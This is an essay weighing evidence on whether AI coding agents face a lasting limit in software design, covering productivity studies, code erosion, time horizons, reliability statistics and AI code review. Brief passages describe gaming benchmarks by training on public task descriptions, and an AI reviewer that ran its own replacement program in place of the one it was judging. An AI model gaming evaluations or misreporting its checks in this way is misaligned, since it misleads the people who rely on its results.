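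Developers who use AI also differ from those who don't. GitClear's *Atlas of Developer Analytics* reports that heavy AI users produce four to ten times as much lasting code as non-users, but also nine times as much code that they soon rewrite or delete. GitClear attributes part of the gap to the kind of people who use AI most. He et al. likewise found that early adopters were far more productive than their colleagues even before they adopted AI. Simply comparing users with non-users would therefore confuse the effects of AI with differences that already existed.

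People may also give AI the easier jobs. In He and colleagues' study, adopting AI raised output by 44% in projects started since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, and the 12% could be due to chance. If routine changes failed 1% of the time and difficult ones 5%, regardless of who wrote them, AI would have a failure rate of 1.4% if 90% of its changes were routine, and people would have a rate of 3% if half of theirs were. AI would look more than twice as reliable without being any better at either kind of work.

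Code changes have also been getting larger, which makes failure rates per change harder to compare over time. DX's *AI-authored code has nearly doubled, but so has PR size* (2026) draws on data from more than 400 companies. A larger change has more room for faults, so a steady failure rate per change could mean that the code has improved. At He and colleagues' company, the median change grew from 35 lines to 61. At the level of AI use reached in April 2026, lines per developer had grown about 2.2-fold and reverts 1.4-fold, so reverts per line fell by roughly a third, but bug fixes per line rose by about 16%.

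All of these comparisons also describe people and agents working together. Human engineers had designed the older systems, and they still chose what to build. The flat revert share is encouraging for that arrangement, but it doesn't measure how well agents would design and maintain a system alone.

### Defects per change and in total

If N changes each introduce d defects on average, the total is N × d. The field data don't show a clear rise in d. The best study, by He and colleagues, found no increase in the share of reverts, but its rising share of bug fixes and DORA's reports of instability are consistent with a moderate rise in d. At companies like the one they studied, it seems unlikely that the average change has become so much worse that engineers notice and undo it at once. The study covers only models up to Opus 4.6 and faults that came to light within months.

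The total number of new defects has probably risen, because N has grown so much. With 3.1 times as many changes, d would have to fall by 68% to keep that number constant, and there is no evidence in the data of an improvement that large. Reverts per developer rose 1.4-fold even though their share of all changes fell. The total matters more than the rate to people who respond to failures. InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026) describes how Spotify reviewed its quality controls as its volume of code changes grew, and changed its testing, its monitoring and its ability to undo releases.

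Software can improve even when engineers introduce more defects than before, if they remove defects faster than they add them. Agents can help by finding and fixing old ones. If the growth in bug fixes at He and colleagues' company came mostly from clearing a backlog, its software may have improved even as it introduced more defects. To find out, a company would have to trace each fix to the change that caused the defect and record how long the defect had been there.

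## Evidence that would tell a capability limit from a temporary gap

When an agent fails to add structural search to the code-search tool, nobody can tell from the failure alone whether later models will fail too. It may come from a capability limit, which later models of this kind would share, or from a temporary gap, which they would close. The elicitation may have been weak, so that the same model would succeed today with clearer instructions or a larger budget. Or the measure may be faulty, for example because a hidden test requires a detail the instructions never mentioned.

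Weak elicitation is really a mild kind of temporary gap, but engineers can fix it without waiting for a new model, so it helps to treat it separately. The explanations predict different results when researchers change one thing and keep the rest the same:

| Explanation | Newer model | Larger budget | Better instructions and feedback | Better test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability limit | Shortfall stops shrinking, generation after generation | Gains run out | Gains run out, unless the feedback supplies the missing judgment | Shortfall remains |
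| Temporary gap | Shortfall shrinks | Some gain | Some gain | Shortfall remains |
| Weak elicitation | Shortfall may persist if the set-up stays the same | Large gain if the budget was too small | Large gain | Shortfall remains |
| Faulty measure | Score may change for reasons unrelated to the ability | Little gain | Little gain, unless it reveals what the test wants | Shortfall disappears |

A capability limit and a temporary gap would both make today's model fall short, whatever its budget or instructions, so experiments on a single model can't settle which one is the cause. Telling them apart clearly requires testing newer models. Even a series of models can't prove a limit, since the next one may succeed, but a limit becomes more likely if the shortfall persists across many releases.

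Experiments with feedback are easy to misread. If someone tells the agent that users will probably want structural search later, and the agent then chooses a good design, that person has made the decision the experiment was meant to test. A compiler's error message contains no such judgment, so researchers who report that feedback closed a gap should say what the feedback contained.

### Erosion in two families of models

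Orlanski and colleagues gave successive models the same problems and the same plain instructions, which makes a comparison across generations possible. Erosion, the share of a program's complexity that lies in overgrown functions, fell with each new GPT model but not with new Opus models:

| Model | Erosion | Strict score | Cost per stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 0.73 | 9.7% | $0.85 |
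| GPT-5.3 Codex | 0.64 | 11.2% | $0.66 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.51 | 10.7% | $0.72 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49 | 14.8% | $1.51 |
| Opus 4.5 | 0.70 | 9.2% | $2.53 |
| Opus 4.6 | 0.75 | 9.7% | $3.17 |
| Opus 4.7 | 0.76 | 8.2% | $2.17 |

A general limit would hold back every model of the present kind. GPT and Opus are both language models that work as coding agents, so a steady fall in erosion in one family is enough to refute a general limit at around 0.7. More spending doesn't explain the fall, because most of the drop came between GPT-5.2 Codex and GPT-5.4, when the cost per stage went down slightly. Improvements to the software that runs the models may have helped.

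The flat erosion results across three Opus releases don't restore the case for a capability limit. A company that rewards passed tests but not tidy structure in training may get models that pass more tests but write equally tangled code. Opus's core score rose from 57.7% to 65.8% over the same releases, which is consistent with that explanation but doesn't prove it. Later, Opus 5.5 wrote much less eroded code when it had a larger reasoning budget, so it would have been wrong to infer a limit on erosion from the three flat releases.

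People who believe in a limit can reasonably reply that the table gives averages over all stages. An average can fall because agents start with cleaner code, even if they keep adding mess as fast as before. Prompts that asked for tidy code mostly improved the starting code without slowing the growth of mess. Naur's argument concerns the effects of accumulating changes, so growth per stage matters more than the average. Erosion also barely predicted whether the next stage would succeed. The GPT series is strong evidence against a limit on tidiness but weak evidence about design.

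### Trends that are easy to misread

In METR's experiment with maintainers, the share of model patches they would accept rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the share that passed the tests, after adjusting for how often maintainers accepted human patches. The standard error was 5.5 points, so the 95% confidence interval for this difference runs from about −1 to 20 points a year.

When METR counted only models that were the best available at their release, the difference between the yearly rise in test scores and in approval shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. Two standard errors either side gives a range of about −20 to 28, so approval could have been falling far behind test scores, keeping up with them or catching up quickly. This comparison included only four models, all Anthropic's. The results also varied by project. Approval rose 21.4 points a year more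 slowly than test scores at Sphinx, but 12.1 points a year faster at scikit-learn.

Even a precise estimate wouldn't reveal a limit. Suppose maintainers always accept the same share *q* of the patches that pass the tests. Approval then rises more slowly than the pass rate by

(1 − *q*) × (yearly rise in the pass rate).

If *q*, the share of passing patches that are approved, stays at one half and the pass rate rises by 20 points a year, the approval rate rises by only 10. The gap between them then widens by 10 points a year, even though passing patches are as good as before. If quality had reached a limit, the approval rate would level off while the pass rate kept rising. METR's data offer slight evidence against such a limit, because the improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was mostly in code quality.

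Percentage scores can also create the appearance of a limit. Suppose each new model fails half as often as the last, so that scores rise from 50% to 75%, 87.5% and 93.75%. The gains shrink from 25 points to 12.5 and then 6.25, and a graph of the scores seems to level off. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that such a graph can't show that AI is "hitting the wall", because no measure of AI has units that always represent the same amount of improvement. Researchers can partly avoid the problem by counting something that matters in itself, such as how many changes a system survives.

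Time horizons have no upper bound, but the human times behind them are uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that a plausible systematic error in those times would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The reason is that if the horizon starts at H₀ and doubles every D months, then after t months it is

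H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/D),

and an error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor changes H₀ but leaves D alone. With the four-month doubling that Newsroom America gives for METR's original graph, a factor of 2.3 amounts to about five months of progress. An error that grows with the length of the task would be more serious. ErnestScribbler couldn't rule one out, because METR may have had stronger people attempt the harder tasks.

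A rising trend can also mislead. *How to game the METR plot* points out that many of METR's task descriptions are public, and that most tasks between 1.5 and 3.5 hours long are cybersecurity contests or machine-learning jobs. A developer could create training data for those tasks, and its models' time horizons would rise without a matching gain on other kinds of work.

All of this is consistent with real progress. In January 2026, Cotra already expected fast progress, with a median forecast of a 24-hour horizon by the end of the year. Seven weeks later, Cotra considered the forecasts for software much too conservative.

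### Success rates at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

AI companies' internal figures cover real work, including work on large existing systems. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, estimates how often agents finished tasks for the company's researchers without human help. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the rate for tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. The gain was about as large on the longer tasks, though we would expect it to be smaller if task length were the limit.

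OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave the agents. Suppose agents finish 50% of easy tasks and 5% of hard ones. If the share of easy tasks rose from 40% to 91%, overall success would double from 23% to 46% with no change in the model. A shift that large in seven months seems unlikely. A change in tasks could also hide improvement, since people who trust their agents more may give them harder work.

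The rates also varied by type of task. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded without help on 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but on only 25% of those that involved writing code to run models and serve them to users. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, presents the 25% figure as a 75% failure rate, which overstates the problem because it counts tasks that succeeded after one hint from a person as failures. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, which covers an earlier OpenAI post, reports that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention.

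Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that about 88% of its code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. The percentage alone fits all four explanations, because it counts a one-line correction the same as a redesign and may include help that the model didn't need but a cautious team gave anyway.

Both companies' figures would be more useful if they tracked the same kinds of task from one model to the next and recorded what people contributed. If engineers could approve designs without correcting them, the gap would be closing. If they no longer had to correct routine code but still had to correct designs as often as before, a limit would become more plausible.

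### Missing generality or uneven training

*Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) calls models "jagged" because they match experts on many hard tasks but fail at others that most people find simple. Sceptics take this unevenness as a sign that models lack general reasoning and do well only where they have had a lot of practice. Optimists answer that developers have simply given models more practice in some areas than in others.

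METR's November results fit the optimists' explanation. Newsroom America reports that reinforcement learning has driven the gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, but is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. The models did worse on this second kind of work. For example, they were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

But a model whose results are uneven because its training was uneven may still lack general intelligence. In Chollet's sense, a generally intelligent system needs little practice in each new area. If a model improves only where developers have built practice for it, its uneven results are what we would expect from a system without that ability. People's skills are uneven too. A database specialist would struggle at first to write a video game, but wouldn't need thousands of scored attempts to learn.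 The useful comparison is therefore how much practice people and models need in a new area.

Ease of checking doesn't explain every difference either. Code for serving models seems fairly easy to check, since a new version should usually give equivalent answers at a lower cost. The low success rate at OpenAI might instead come from the size of its internal systems, difficulty testing on realistic hardware, or the difficulty of the particular jobs.

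An experiment on transfer would help. Developers could train a model on one kind of system, measure it on another, and calculate

T = (gain on the untrained kind) / (gain on the trained kind).

Suppose training on payroll systems raises a model's payroll score by 20 points. If its score on equally hard hospital-scheduling systems rises by 15 points, T is 0.75, and the model has learned something general about design. If the hospital-scheduling score rises by only one point, T is 0.05, and developers would have to train the model for each field separately.

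A reader commenting on *Computational Complexity as an Intuition Pump for LLM Generality* argued that people almost never solve truly new problems and mostly apply concepts they learned from others. On that view, a model with limited generality could do nearly all the work and refer the rest to a person. This is sensible for ordinary business software, as long as the model can detect when a problem is truly new.

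### Experiments that could settle more

The most direct way to look for a limit is to give each new generation of models the same project. Carlini did this informally with the C compiler. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a more controlled pilot, which randomly assigned people to work with either Claude Fable 5 or Opus 4.6. Participants had eight hours of active work to speed up a program that trains a model. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight.

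The pilot measured people and models together, on a goal that can be scored by timing, so it has little bearing on design. The same method would work for a system that has to absorb unforeseen requests. Researchers would hold the requests, budget and tools constant, and keep them all private so that later models couldn't train on them. If each generation of models got further before its changes began to break things, that would suggest the gap is temporary. A limit would become likely if several generations from different companies wrote better code but kept making the same kind of structural mistake, even with generous budgets.

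An agent should also have to live with its own design for dozens of changes, because slow decay looks harmless at first. Suppose each change makes the next one more expensive by a fraction *g*. After *k* changes, the cost of a change has grown by a factor of

(1 + *g*)^*k*.

The longest *SlopCodeBench* problems have seven changes after the first version. After seven changes, the factor is 1.15 if *g* is 2% and 1.41 if *g* is 5%. Some requests are harder than others, and that variation could easily hide an effect of this size. After 50 changes, the factors are 2.7 and 11.5. Orlanski and colleagues cite a benchmark by Deng and colleagues that chains agents' work across 98 milestones and reports pass rates falling from 80% to 38%. The benchmark scores only whether tests pass, so it doesn't measure how the code's structure changes.

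Pan and colleagues found that leftover faults caused most of the harm in short sequences, so a long experiment needs a second version in which someone repairs every known fault before the next change. If the repairs kept costs steady, the agent's problem would be poor checking rather than poor design. If costs kept climbing, researchers would have to compare the agent's *g* with that of human teams handling the same requests, and see whether the agent's *g* fell with newer models. A *g* that stayed well above the human figure over many generations of models would be evidence of a capability limit.

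Tasks without an oracle would test whether an agent can supply the judgment that existing programs supplied in the compiler project and MirrorCode. A client could describe a need in a page of prose, answer questions by text and use the finished system for six months. The agent would get no tests and no older program to copy. Human engineers would do the same job under the same conditions, and the client would rate the results without knowing who built each system. A matching set of projects with full test suites would show how much worse each builder did without an oracle.

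If the drop in agents' scores without an oracle shrank with each generation of models, the gap would be temporary. If scores with an oracle approached perfect while scores without one stayed the same, sceptics would have their best evidence yet. Slow improvement would count against a limit, though it might disappoint anyone who expected judgment to improve as fast as coding. The test takes six months, so newer models will have replaced the ones being tested before it ends.

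Unfamiliar domains bear most directly on general intelligence. Researchers could invent a tax system with its own logic after a model's training had ended, and ask for software to administer it. They would also ask for software for an ordinary tax system of the same size, with equally good tests. People find unfamiliar work harder too, so the number to watch is the agent's extra loss:

(agent's familiar score − agent's unfamiliar score) − (people's familiar score − people's unfamiliar score).

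If agents' scores fall from 70% on familiar tasks to 40% on novel ones, and people's scores fall from 80% to 65%, the agents' extra loss is 15 points (30 − 15). If that extra loss disappeared in later models, it would be strong evidence against the claim that system design needs something these models lack. If it stayed at 15 points while both of the agents' scores rose, the agents would be getting better at software without getting better at handling novelty.

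Budgets matter because a model can be capable in principle and still too inefficient to use. The forum essay on computational complexity explains how this might happen. A system that relies on memorised patterns needs capacity that grows with the variety of its tasks, while a system that learns as it works can get by with a fixed amount. Suppose that a sound system of size S costs

C = *a*S^*b*

to build. Cheaper computing lowers *a*. If *b* is 1, a tenfold fall in *a* lets the same money pay for a system ten times as large. If *b* is 2, as with insertion sort, the system can be only 3.2 times as large.

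Researchers could estimate *b* by having agents build systems of several sizes and plotting the cost of reaching the same standard. Large systems are disproportionately expensive for human teams too, as Brooks explained, so the agents' *b* should be compared with theirs. If *b* fell towards the human figure with newer models, that would be evidence that the gap is temporary. If *a* fell while *b* stayed high, models would keep getting cheaper on systems of a familiar size but still have trouble with somewhat larger ones.

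The budget test should include runs with and without an oracle that identifies successful attempts. An agent that succeeds on 10% of its attempts has an 88% chance of at least one success in 20 tries, but it can use that success only if something identifies which try worked. Without an oracle, a larger budget may just produce more candidates.

### Moving the goalposts

Optimists often accuse sceptics of moving the goalposts. The forum essay caricatures a sceptic who says language models will never solve a certain task, learns that they have solved it, decides it doesn't count and names another. The accusation is fair if the sceptic offered the task as a real test and changed the terms only after the models passed it.

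Sceptics reply that a benchmark is only a sign of an ability, and that the sign can stop working once developers train for it. How much a pass should change anyone's mind depends on the ratio

P(pass | ability) / P(pass | no ability).

Suppose that a model with real design ability has an 80% chance of passing a test, and one without it has a 10% chance. A pass is strong evidence of the ability, because it is eight times as likely from a model that has it. If developers then train on similar tasks, the chances might become 90% and 60%. A pass would then be only 1.5 times as likely from a model with the ability, and sceptics would be right to give it less weight. A failure would still be informative, because a model without the ability would be four times as likely to fail (40% against 10%). Sceptics can therefore give failures more weight than passes without being inconsistent.

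Sceptics still can't treat passes as worthless. Eight passes on independent tests, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, multiply the odds that the model has the ability by about 26. The true factor would be smaller because real benchmarks overlap and developers train for many of them at once. Even so, someone who remains exactly as sceptical after years of passed tests is no longer responding to evidence.

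Optimists also shift their claims. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes how people shared a graph about software tasks as a sign that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. Failures also can't disprove the prediction that the next model will fix a problem, unless the person making it says how many models to wait for.

Both sides could state in advance what results would change their minds. For the test with dozens of changes, sceptics could specify the number of changes, the budget and the growth in cost that would persuade them they were wrong. Optimists could specify how many generations without improvement would persuade them that there is a limit. Opus's three releases without improvement suggest that three from one company are too few to show one.

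They would also have to agree on what counts as a model of the present kind. Suppose a future model updates its own weights as it works, retains the reasons for each design decision, and keeps unfamiliar systems sound for years. Optimists would call it the next step in the present approach, while sceptics would say that it took a new approach, as they had always predicted. Both sides could claim to have been right unless they had agreed on the definition beforehand.

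## What each answer implies for trusting AI-produced software

Companies have to decide how far to trust AI-produced software long before anyone can show whether the shortfall is permanent. Time horizons are of limited use for this decision, because they usually measure the length of task that a model completes half the time, and software such as a payroll system has to be far more reliable than that. The same model's time horizon at 99% reliability is much shorter, but researchers are unsure by how much.

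### From half the time to nearly every time

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple way to estimate it. Suppose an agent is equally likely to fail in each minute of a task, counting in minutes of human working time. Its chance of success then halves whenever the task gets longer by a fixed amount, much as a radioactive sample decays. If T₅₀ is the agent's 50% horizon, its chance of completing a task of length t is

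2^(−t/T₅₀),

and its horizon at success rate p is

T_p = T₅₀ × log₂(1/p).

An agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would have an 80% horizon of about five hours, a 99% horizon of about 14 minutes, and a 99.9% horizon of 83 seconds. Ord estimated that, with time horizons doubling every seven months, the 99% horizon would reach any given length about four years after the 50% horizon. If the doubling time is four months, the delay is about two years.

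The model fitted METR's early data roughly as well as METR's own curve, with one fewer parameter. It predicts an 80% horizon 0.32 times as long as the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the ratio was about 0.25 (15 minutes to 59 minutes). *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper on time horizons, found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, and had too little data to measure 95% horizons with confidence.

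A constant failure rate makes sense if a task is a chain of steps and one mistake ruins it. Agents that test and correct their own work don't fit this model. If an agent repairs a share r of its mistakes before they do harm, its failure rate is multiplied by 1 − r and all its horizons by 1/(1 − r). An agent that repaired 90% of the mistakes in the example above would have a 99% horizon of about two hours and 20 minutes. People may already correct their mistakes this way. In METR's data, they succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. A constant failure rate would therefore predict about 0.4% success at 12 hours, but their success rate was above 20%. As Ord notes, combining people of different ability in one curve could produce the same pattern.

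In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, withdrew the constant rate in response to an analysis by Gus Hamilton. Hamilton's curve has a second parameter, k, and gives

T_p = T₅₀ × [log₂(1/p)]^(1/k).

The earlier model is the case where k = 1. Hamilton estimated k at about 0.6 for AI models, which cuts the 99% horizon in the example from 14 minutes to about 50 seconds. But METR's curve fits the data slightly better than Hamilton's and predicts a 99% horizon 20 times as long. Ord concluded that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain".

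Zhao (2026) shows in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that a value of k below 1 can't establish that agents become less likely to fail as they get further into a task, because tasks also differ in difficulty. Suppose half of all tasks are hard, with a half-life of one hour, and half are easy, with a half-life of 100 hours. Agents will then complete 75% of one-hour tasks and 47% of ten-hour tasks. A constant failure rate fitted to the one-hour result would predict only 5% success on ten-hour tasks. Someone who compared that prediction with the 47% might conclude that agents become more reliable as they work, although the failure rate never changes within any task.

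Repeated runs of the same task give better evidence. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's repeated runs in which all runs had the same result for 83% of model-task pairs. If the runs were independent, the figure would be about 60%. Failures therefore tend to recur on the same tasks, so trying again helps less than it would if failures were random.

Zhao also tested whether the early steps of a task get harder when the task is longer. In four experiments with two open models, asking for twice as many steps lowered accuracy on the steps that both versions shared. Longer lists in the prompt seemed to cause much of the loss. If this also happens with software, an agent's success on small, separate changes will overstate its reliability on the same changes within a big job.

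Some declines are also sudden. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) measured success as tasks got longer and found steady decay in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. In the others, strong models stayed nearly perfect up to a certain length and then failed sharply. A company that tested such a model only on short jobs would see no sign that it fails on longer ones.

Models can be inconsistent even on very easy questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests them on 136 groups of four closely related questions that most people can answer, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. Their average fell to 86% when a group counted as correct only if the model answered all four questions correctly on all four tries. If errors were independent, a model that was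 right 97% of the time would get all sixteen answers right only 61% of the time, so the errors must cluster on particular questions.

Kelly and colleagues started from questions that some model had already got wrong, gave the models no tools, and found that 73% of wrong answers came from misreading images. The exam is therefore weak evidence about programming. People also made mistakes; one person answering once was right 91% of the time.

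### Small risks over many changes

If each change to a program has a 1% chance of introducing a regression that nobody notices, the chance that n changes introduce none is

0.99^n.

If each change to a system independently has a 1% chance of introducing a fault, the chance of making 100 changes without a fault is about 37%. To raise that to 90%, a team would need to cut the risk per change to about 0.1%.

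A system that gets 100 changes a year for ten years, each with a 1% risk of introducing such a regression, will pick up about ten. How much they matter depends partly on how long they last. The average number in the system is the number introduced per year multiplied by the average number of years before each is removed. At one a year, the system contains half a regression on average if each takes six months to find and fix, and four if each takes four years. A team that uses agents to make three times as many changes therefore has to find and fix each regression in a third of the time to keep that average the same. Pan and colleagues' experiment suggests that agents won't do this unprompted, since they rarely repaired faults left by earlier tasks.

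### What testing can't show

Relatively few tests can demonstrate moderate reliability. If a program handles n independent random cases without a failure, its failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. For example, 3,000 correct payslips indicate that fewer than one in 1,000 will be wrong, as long as future payslips resemble the ones in the test. This reasoning doesn't work for security, because attackers don't choose inputs at random.

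The method is also impractical when the required failure rate is very low. To show that a controller fails less than once in a billion hours, engineers would have to run it without failure for three billion hours, or about 340,000 years. Ten thousand copies running in parallel would still take 34 years.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 NASA paper, Butler and Finelli considered several ways around this. Repairing each bug as it appears doesn't help enough, because the remaining bugs are rarer and take longer to find. They extrapolated from data on six experimental programs and estimated that finding the last bug that mattered would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years. They also quoted the statistician Bev Littlewood, who wrote that even if a system were this reliable, "we could not assure ourselves of that achievement in an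 acceptable time".

Butler and Finelli found one exception, for programs that receive inputs rarely but can be tested quickly. A program that gets one input a day but can be tested ten times a second would need about 16 months of testing to meet a standard of one failure in a billion ten-hour periods. A flight controller, which handles ten or more inputs a second, would need more than a million years.

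Confidence in very high reliability therefore has to come partly from trust in the design. The chance of a failure in a given hour is

P(dangerous fault in the design) × P(failure in that hour, given such a fault).

If engineers are 99% sure that a design contains no dangerous fault, and tests show that a fault would cause a failure less than once in 100,000 hours, the risk of failure is below one in ten million per hour. The tests would take 300,000 hours, or about four months with 100 copies running at once. The 99% comes from the engineers' judgment of the design, the proofs, and the people or models that produced them, because the tests show only how rarely a fault would cause a failure.

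### Errors that authors and checkers share

One old idea for avoiding such judgments is to have several teams write the same program and use the output that most versions agree on. If the versions fail independently, two of three will rarely be wrong at once. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. They accepted each program only after it passed 200 tests, and then ran a million more.

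Six of the programs never failed, and each of the others succeeded on more than 99% of the tests. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 tests. Independent failures at the programs' individual rates would have produced about 126 such tests. About half of the faults appeared in more than one program. Several programmers forgot one of the ways in which three points can lie on a straight line, and four assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was equivalent to comparing the angles. The specification was clear on these points, but the programmers found the same things difficult.

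Supporters of voting criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. According to Butler and Finelli, other researchers' experiments confirmed the result.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by coding agents, using many models and three programming languages. At least two programs failed together on 429 tests, when 115 such tests were expected. Many agents made the same geometric mistake. They needed the smallest circle that contains three points but calculated the circle that passes through all three, which can be larger.

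Majority voting still reduced the average number of failures in a million tests, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. But one bad program caused more than half of all the single-program failures, and the other 47 programs averaged about 173. So most of the improvement came from outvoting that one program, which a longer acceptance test would probably have rejected.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found a similar pattern across 12 models and 224 programming-contest problems. Voting among five programs raised the share of fully correct results from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have produced. When the same model wrote every version, voting achieved less than 30% of the possible gain, so using different models helps but doesn't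 make the errors independent.

AI reviewers may have the same weaknesses as the AI that wrote the code. *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that agents can replace human reviewers, but accepts that a reviewer from the same model family as the author may miss the kinds of fault the author tends to produce. It recommends requiring agreement among several different models. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which AI-written checkers made tightly clustered errors, while people's errors were spread widely. None of the work it reviews directly tested how often an AI author and an AI reviewer miss the same faults.

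There is better evidence on how much AI reviewers miss overall. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) tested three Claude 5.5 models as reviewers of 90 patches that agents had written for Django, a Python web framework. All the patches had passed a benchmark's tests, but 55 were wrong by a stricter standard. The reviewers could run code and write their own tests. At high reasoning effort, Opus 5.5 accepted 45% of the wrong patches, Sonnet 5.5 accepted 49% and Haiku 5.5 accepted 51%.

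Such a reviewer is useful but can't be the only check. Averaged across all the models and settings, reviewers accepted 45% of wrong patches and rejected 9% of correct ones. If one patch in six is wrong, review at those rates would reduce the share of wrong patches among those accepted from 17% to 9%. The reviewers' true performance may be better, because for 32 of the 55 patches counted as wrong, the original request may not have required what the stricter test checked. The patches also came from many different agents, so the study doesn't show whether a model is especially likely to miss its own mistakes.

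AI review does better on small programs with exact specifications. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026), a coding agent accepted none of 157 faulty programs, but it rejected 18% of 143 correct ones. It rarely tested the program it was judging. In nearly all the runs where it used commands, it replaced the program with its own version and ran that.

### A throwaway tool

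Someone who wants to rename 2,000 holiday photos by date can ask an AI for a script, run it on a copy of the photos and look at the result. People who think sound design needs general intelligence have little reason to object, because the job is familiar and nobody will have to change the script later. Those who expect models to improve would say that models are already good enough for this. Those who rely on checking would point out that the user can easily see whether the names are right. If the script has a 1% chance of failing, the user risks losing only a few minutes.

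The copy matters because a faulty script with access to the originals could destroy them. The results of a temporary tool can also outlast it. If a manager uses a script once to work out which of a company's shops lose money, a wrong total will look as plausible as a right one, and someone may close the wrong shop. The manager should calculate the results for a few shops by hand before relying on the rest. Asking the same model to write the script again is a weaker check, because Nogueira and colleagues often found that versions from one model failed on the same cases.

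### A business system that has to last ten years

The positions differ most on systems like payroll, which are too important to check by eye and change too often to test only once.

| Position | Who specifies | Who reviews | Evidence before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound design needs general intelligence | Engineers who know both the office and the code | The same engineers, for every change to the structure | The engineers can explain the change and predict what it will affect |
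| The shortfall is temporary | People at first, with agents gradually taking over | People, who check less as the agents' record improves | The model's results on the company's own past changes |
| Reliability comes from checking | Payroll staff and testers | Several different kinds of check, not all of them AI | Agreement with the old system, and a measured rate of catching faults |

If the first position is right, the company has to limit structural changes to as many as its engineers can follow. Agents can still write most of the code. The engineers can check their understanding by predicting which tests will fail when an agent removes a module from a trial copy. Limiting changes gives up some of the speed that makes agents attractive, and companies may not keep to the limit. At the firm that He and colleagues studied, people reviewed a smaller share of changes as the number of changes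 grew.

A company that expects better models can accept some untidy code now and have a later model clean it up. That is reasonable for a tangled function, which an agent can rewrite if the tests are good. But a later model can't recover information that nobody kept, such as the reason for an unusual rule about unpaid leave. So the company should save its requests, tests and reasons in a form that any later model can use.

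A company should also test each new model before trusting it with more. For example, it could have the model redo 200 past changes whose results the company knows, and keep those changes private so that model developers can't train on them. Even if none of the model's 200 attempts contained a serious fault, the true rate could be as high as 1.5%, which would mean about 15 serious faults in the next 1,000 changes. A company that reduced human review because of this result would still need a way to find and undo bad changes quickly.

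A company that relies on checking would run the new payroll system beside the old one for several months and investigate every difference. Once the tax rules change, the old system is no longer a reliable reference, so payroll staff have to work out some correct results themselves. The company can also measure how well its checks work by planting known faults. If the checks catch 45 of 50, roughly 10% of similar faults will get through. Real faults may be harder to catch, because people can only plant faults they have thought of.

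A company that can't tell which position is right can still take most of these precautions, since good tests and recorded reasons for design decisions are useful in every case. The expensive precaution is keeping engineers who know the system well enough to take it over. If the company keeps them and agents turn out not to need them, it will have paid their salaries unnecessarily. If it lets them go and agents can't maintain the design, it will have nobody to ask, like the programmers who inherited Naur's compiler.

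### A life-critical controller

An infusion pump delivers drugs into a patient's vein, and a fault in its software could kill the patient. The limit on testing applies whichever position is right, so the pump's makers have to rely on their judgment that the design contains no dangerous fault. When an AI model produced the design, the positions lead to different estimates of how likely that judgment is to be correct.

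Someone who thinks models lack the necessary reasoning will want clinicians and safety engineers to set the requirements, and human engineers to choose the structure and understand all of it. Agents could write code that follows that design and look for faults in it. The pump's makers would have to show that people had considered each way it could harm a patient and what would prevent that harm.

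Someone who expects models to become good enough would still find it hard to show that a particular model was. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of a model's designs contain a dangerous fault, engineers would need a sample of about 300 designs with no such faults. Finding out whether the designs had any would take years of use, and newer models replace old ones within months. A developer could argue that a new model is at least as good as its predecessor, but would need evidence that this was true for rare, dangerous faults as well as ordinary tasks.

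The case for relying on checks is stronger for the pump controller than for payroll. A controller can be small, its requirements change slowly, and AI is reducing the work needed for proofs. A proof can remove the need to trust whoever wrote the code, but not the need to trust the specification. Knight and Leveson's result is a reason not to have one model write the specification, the code and the tests, since all three could contain the same misunderstanding. People who know how nurses use the pump should write or at least read the specification, and a separate group should look for hazards the specification leaves out.

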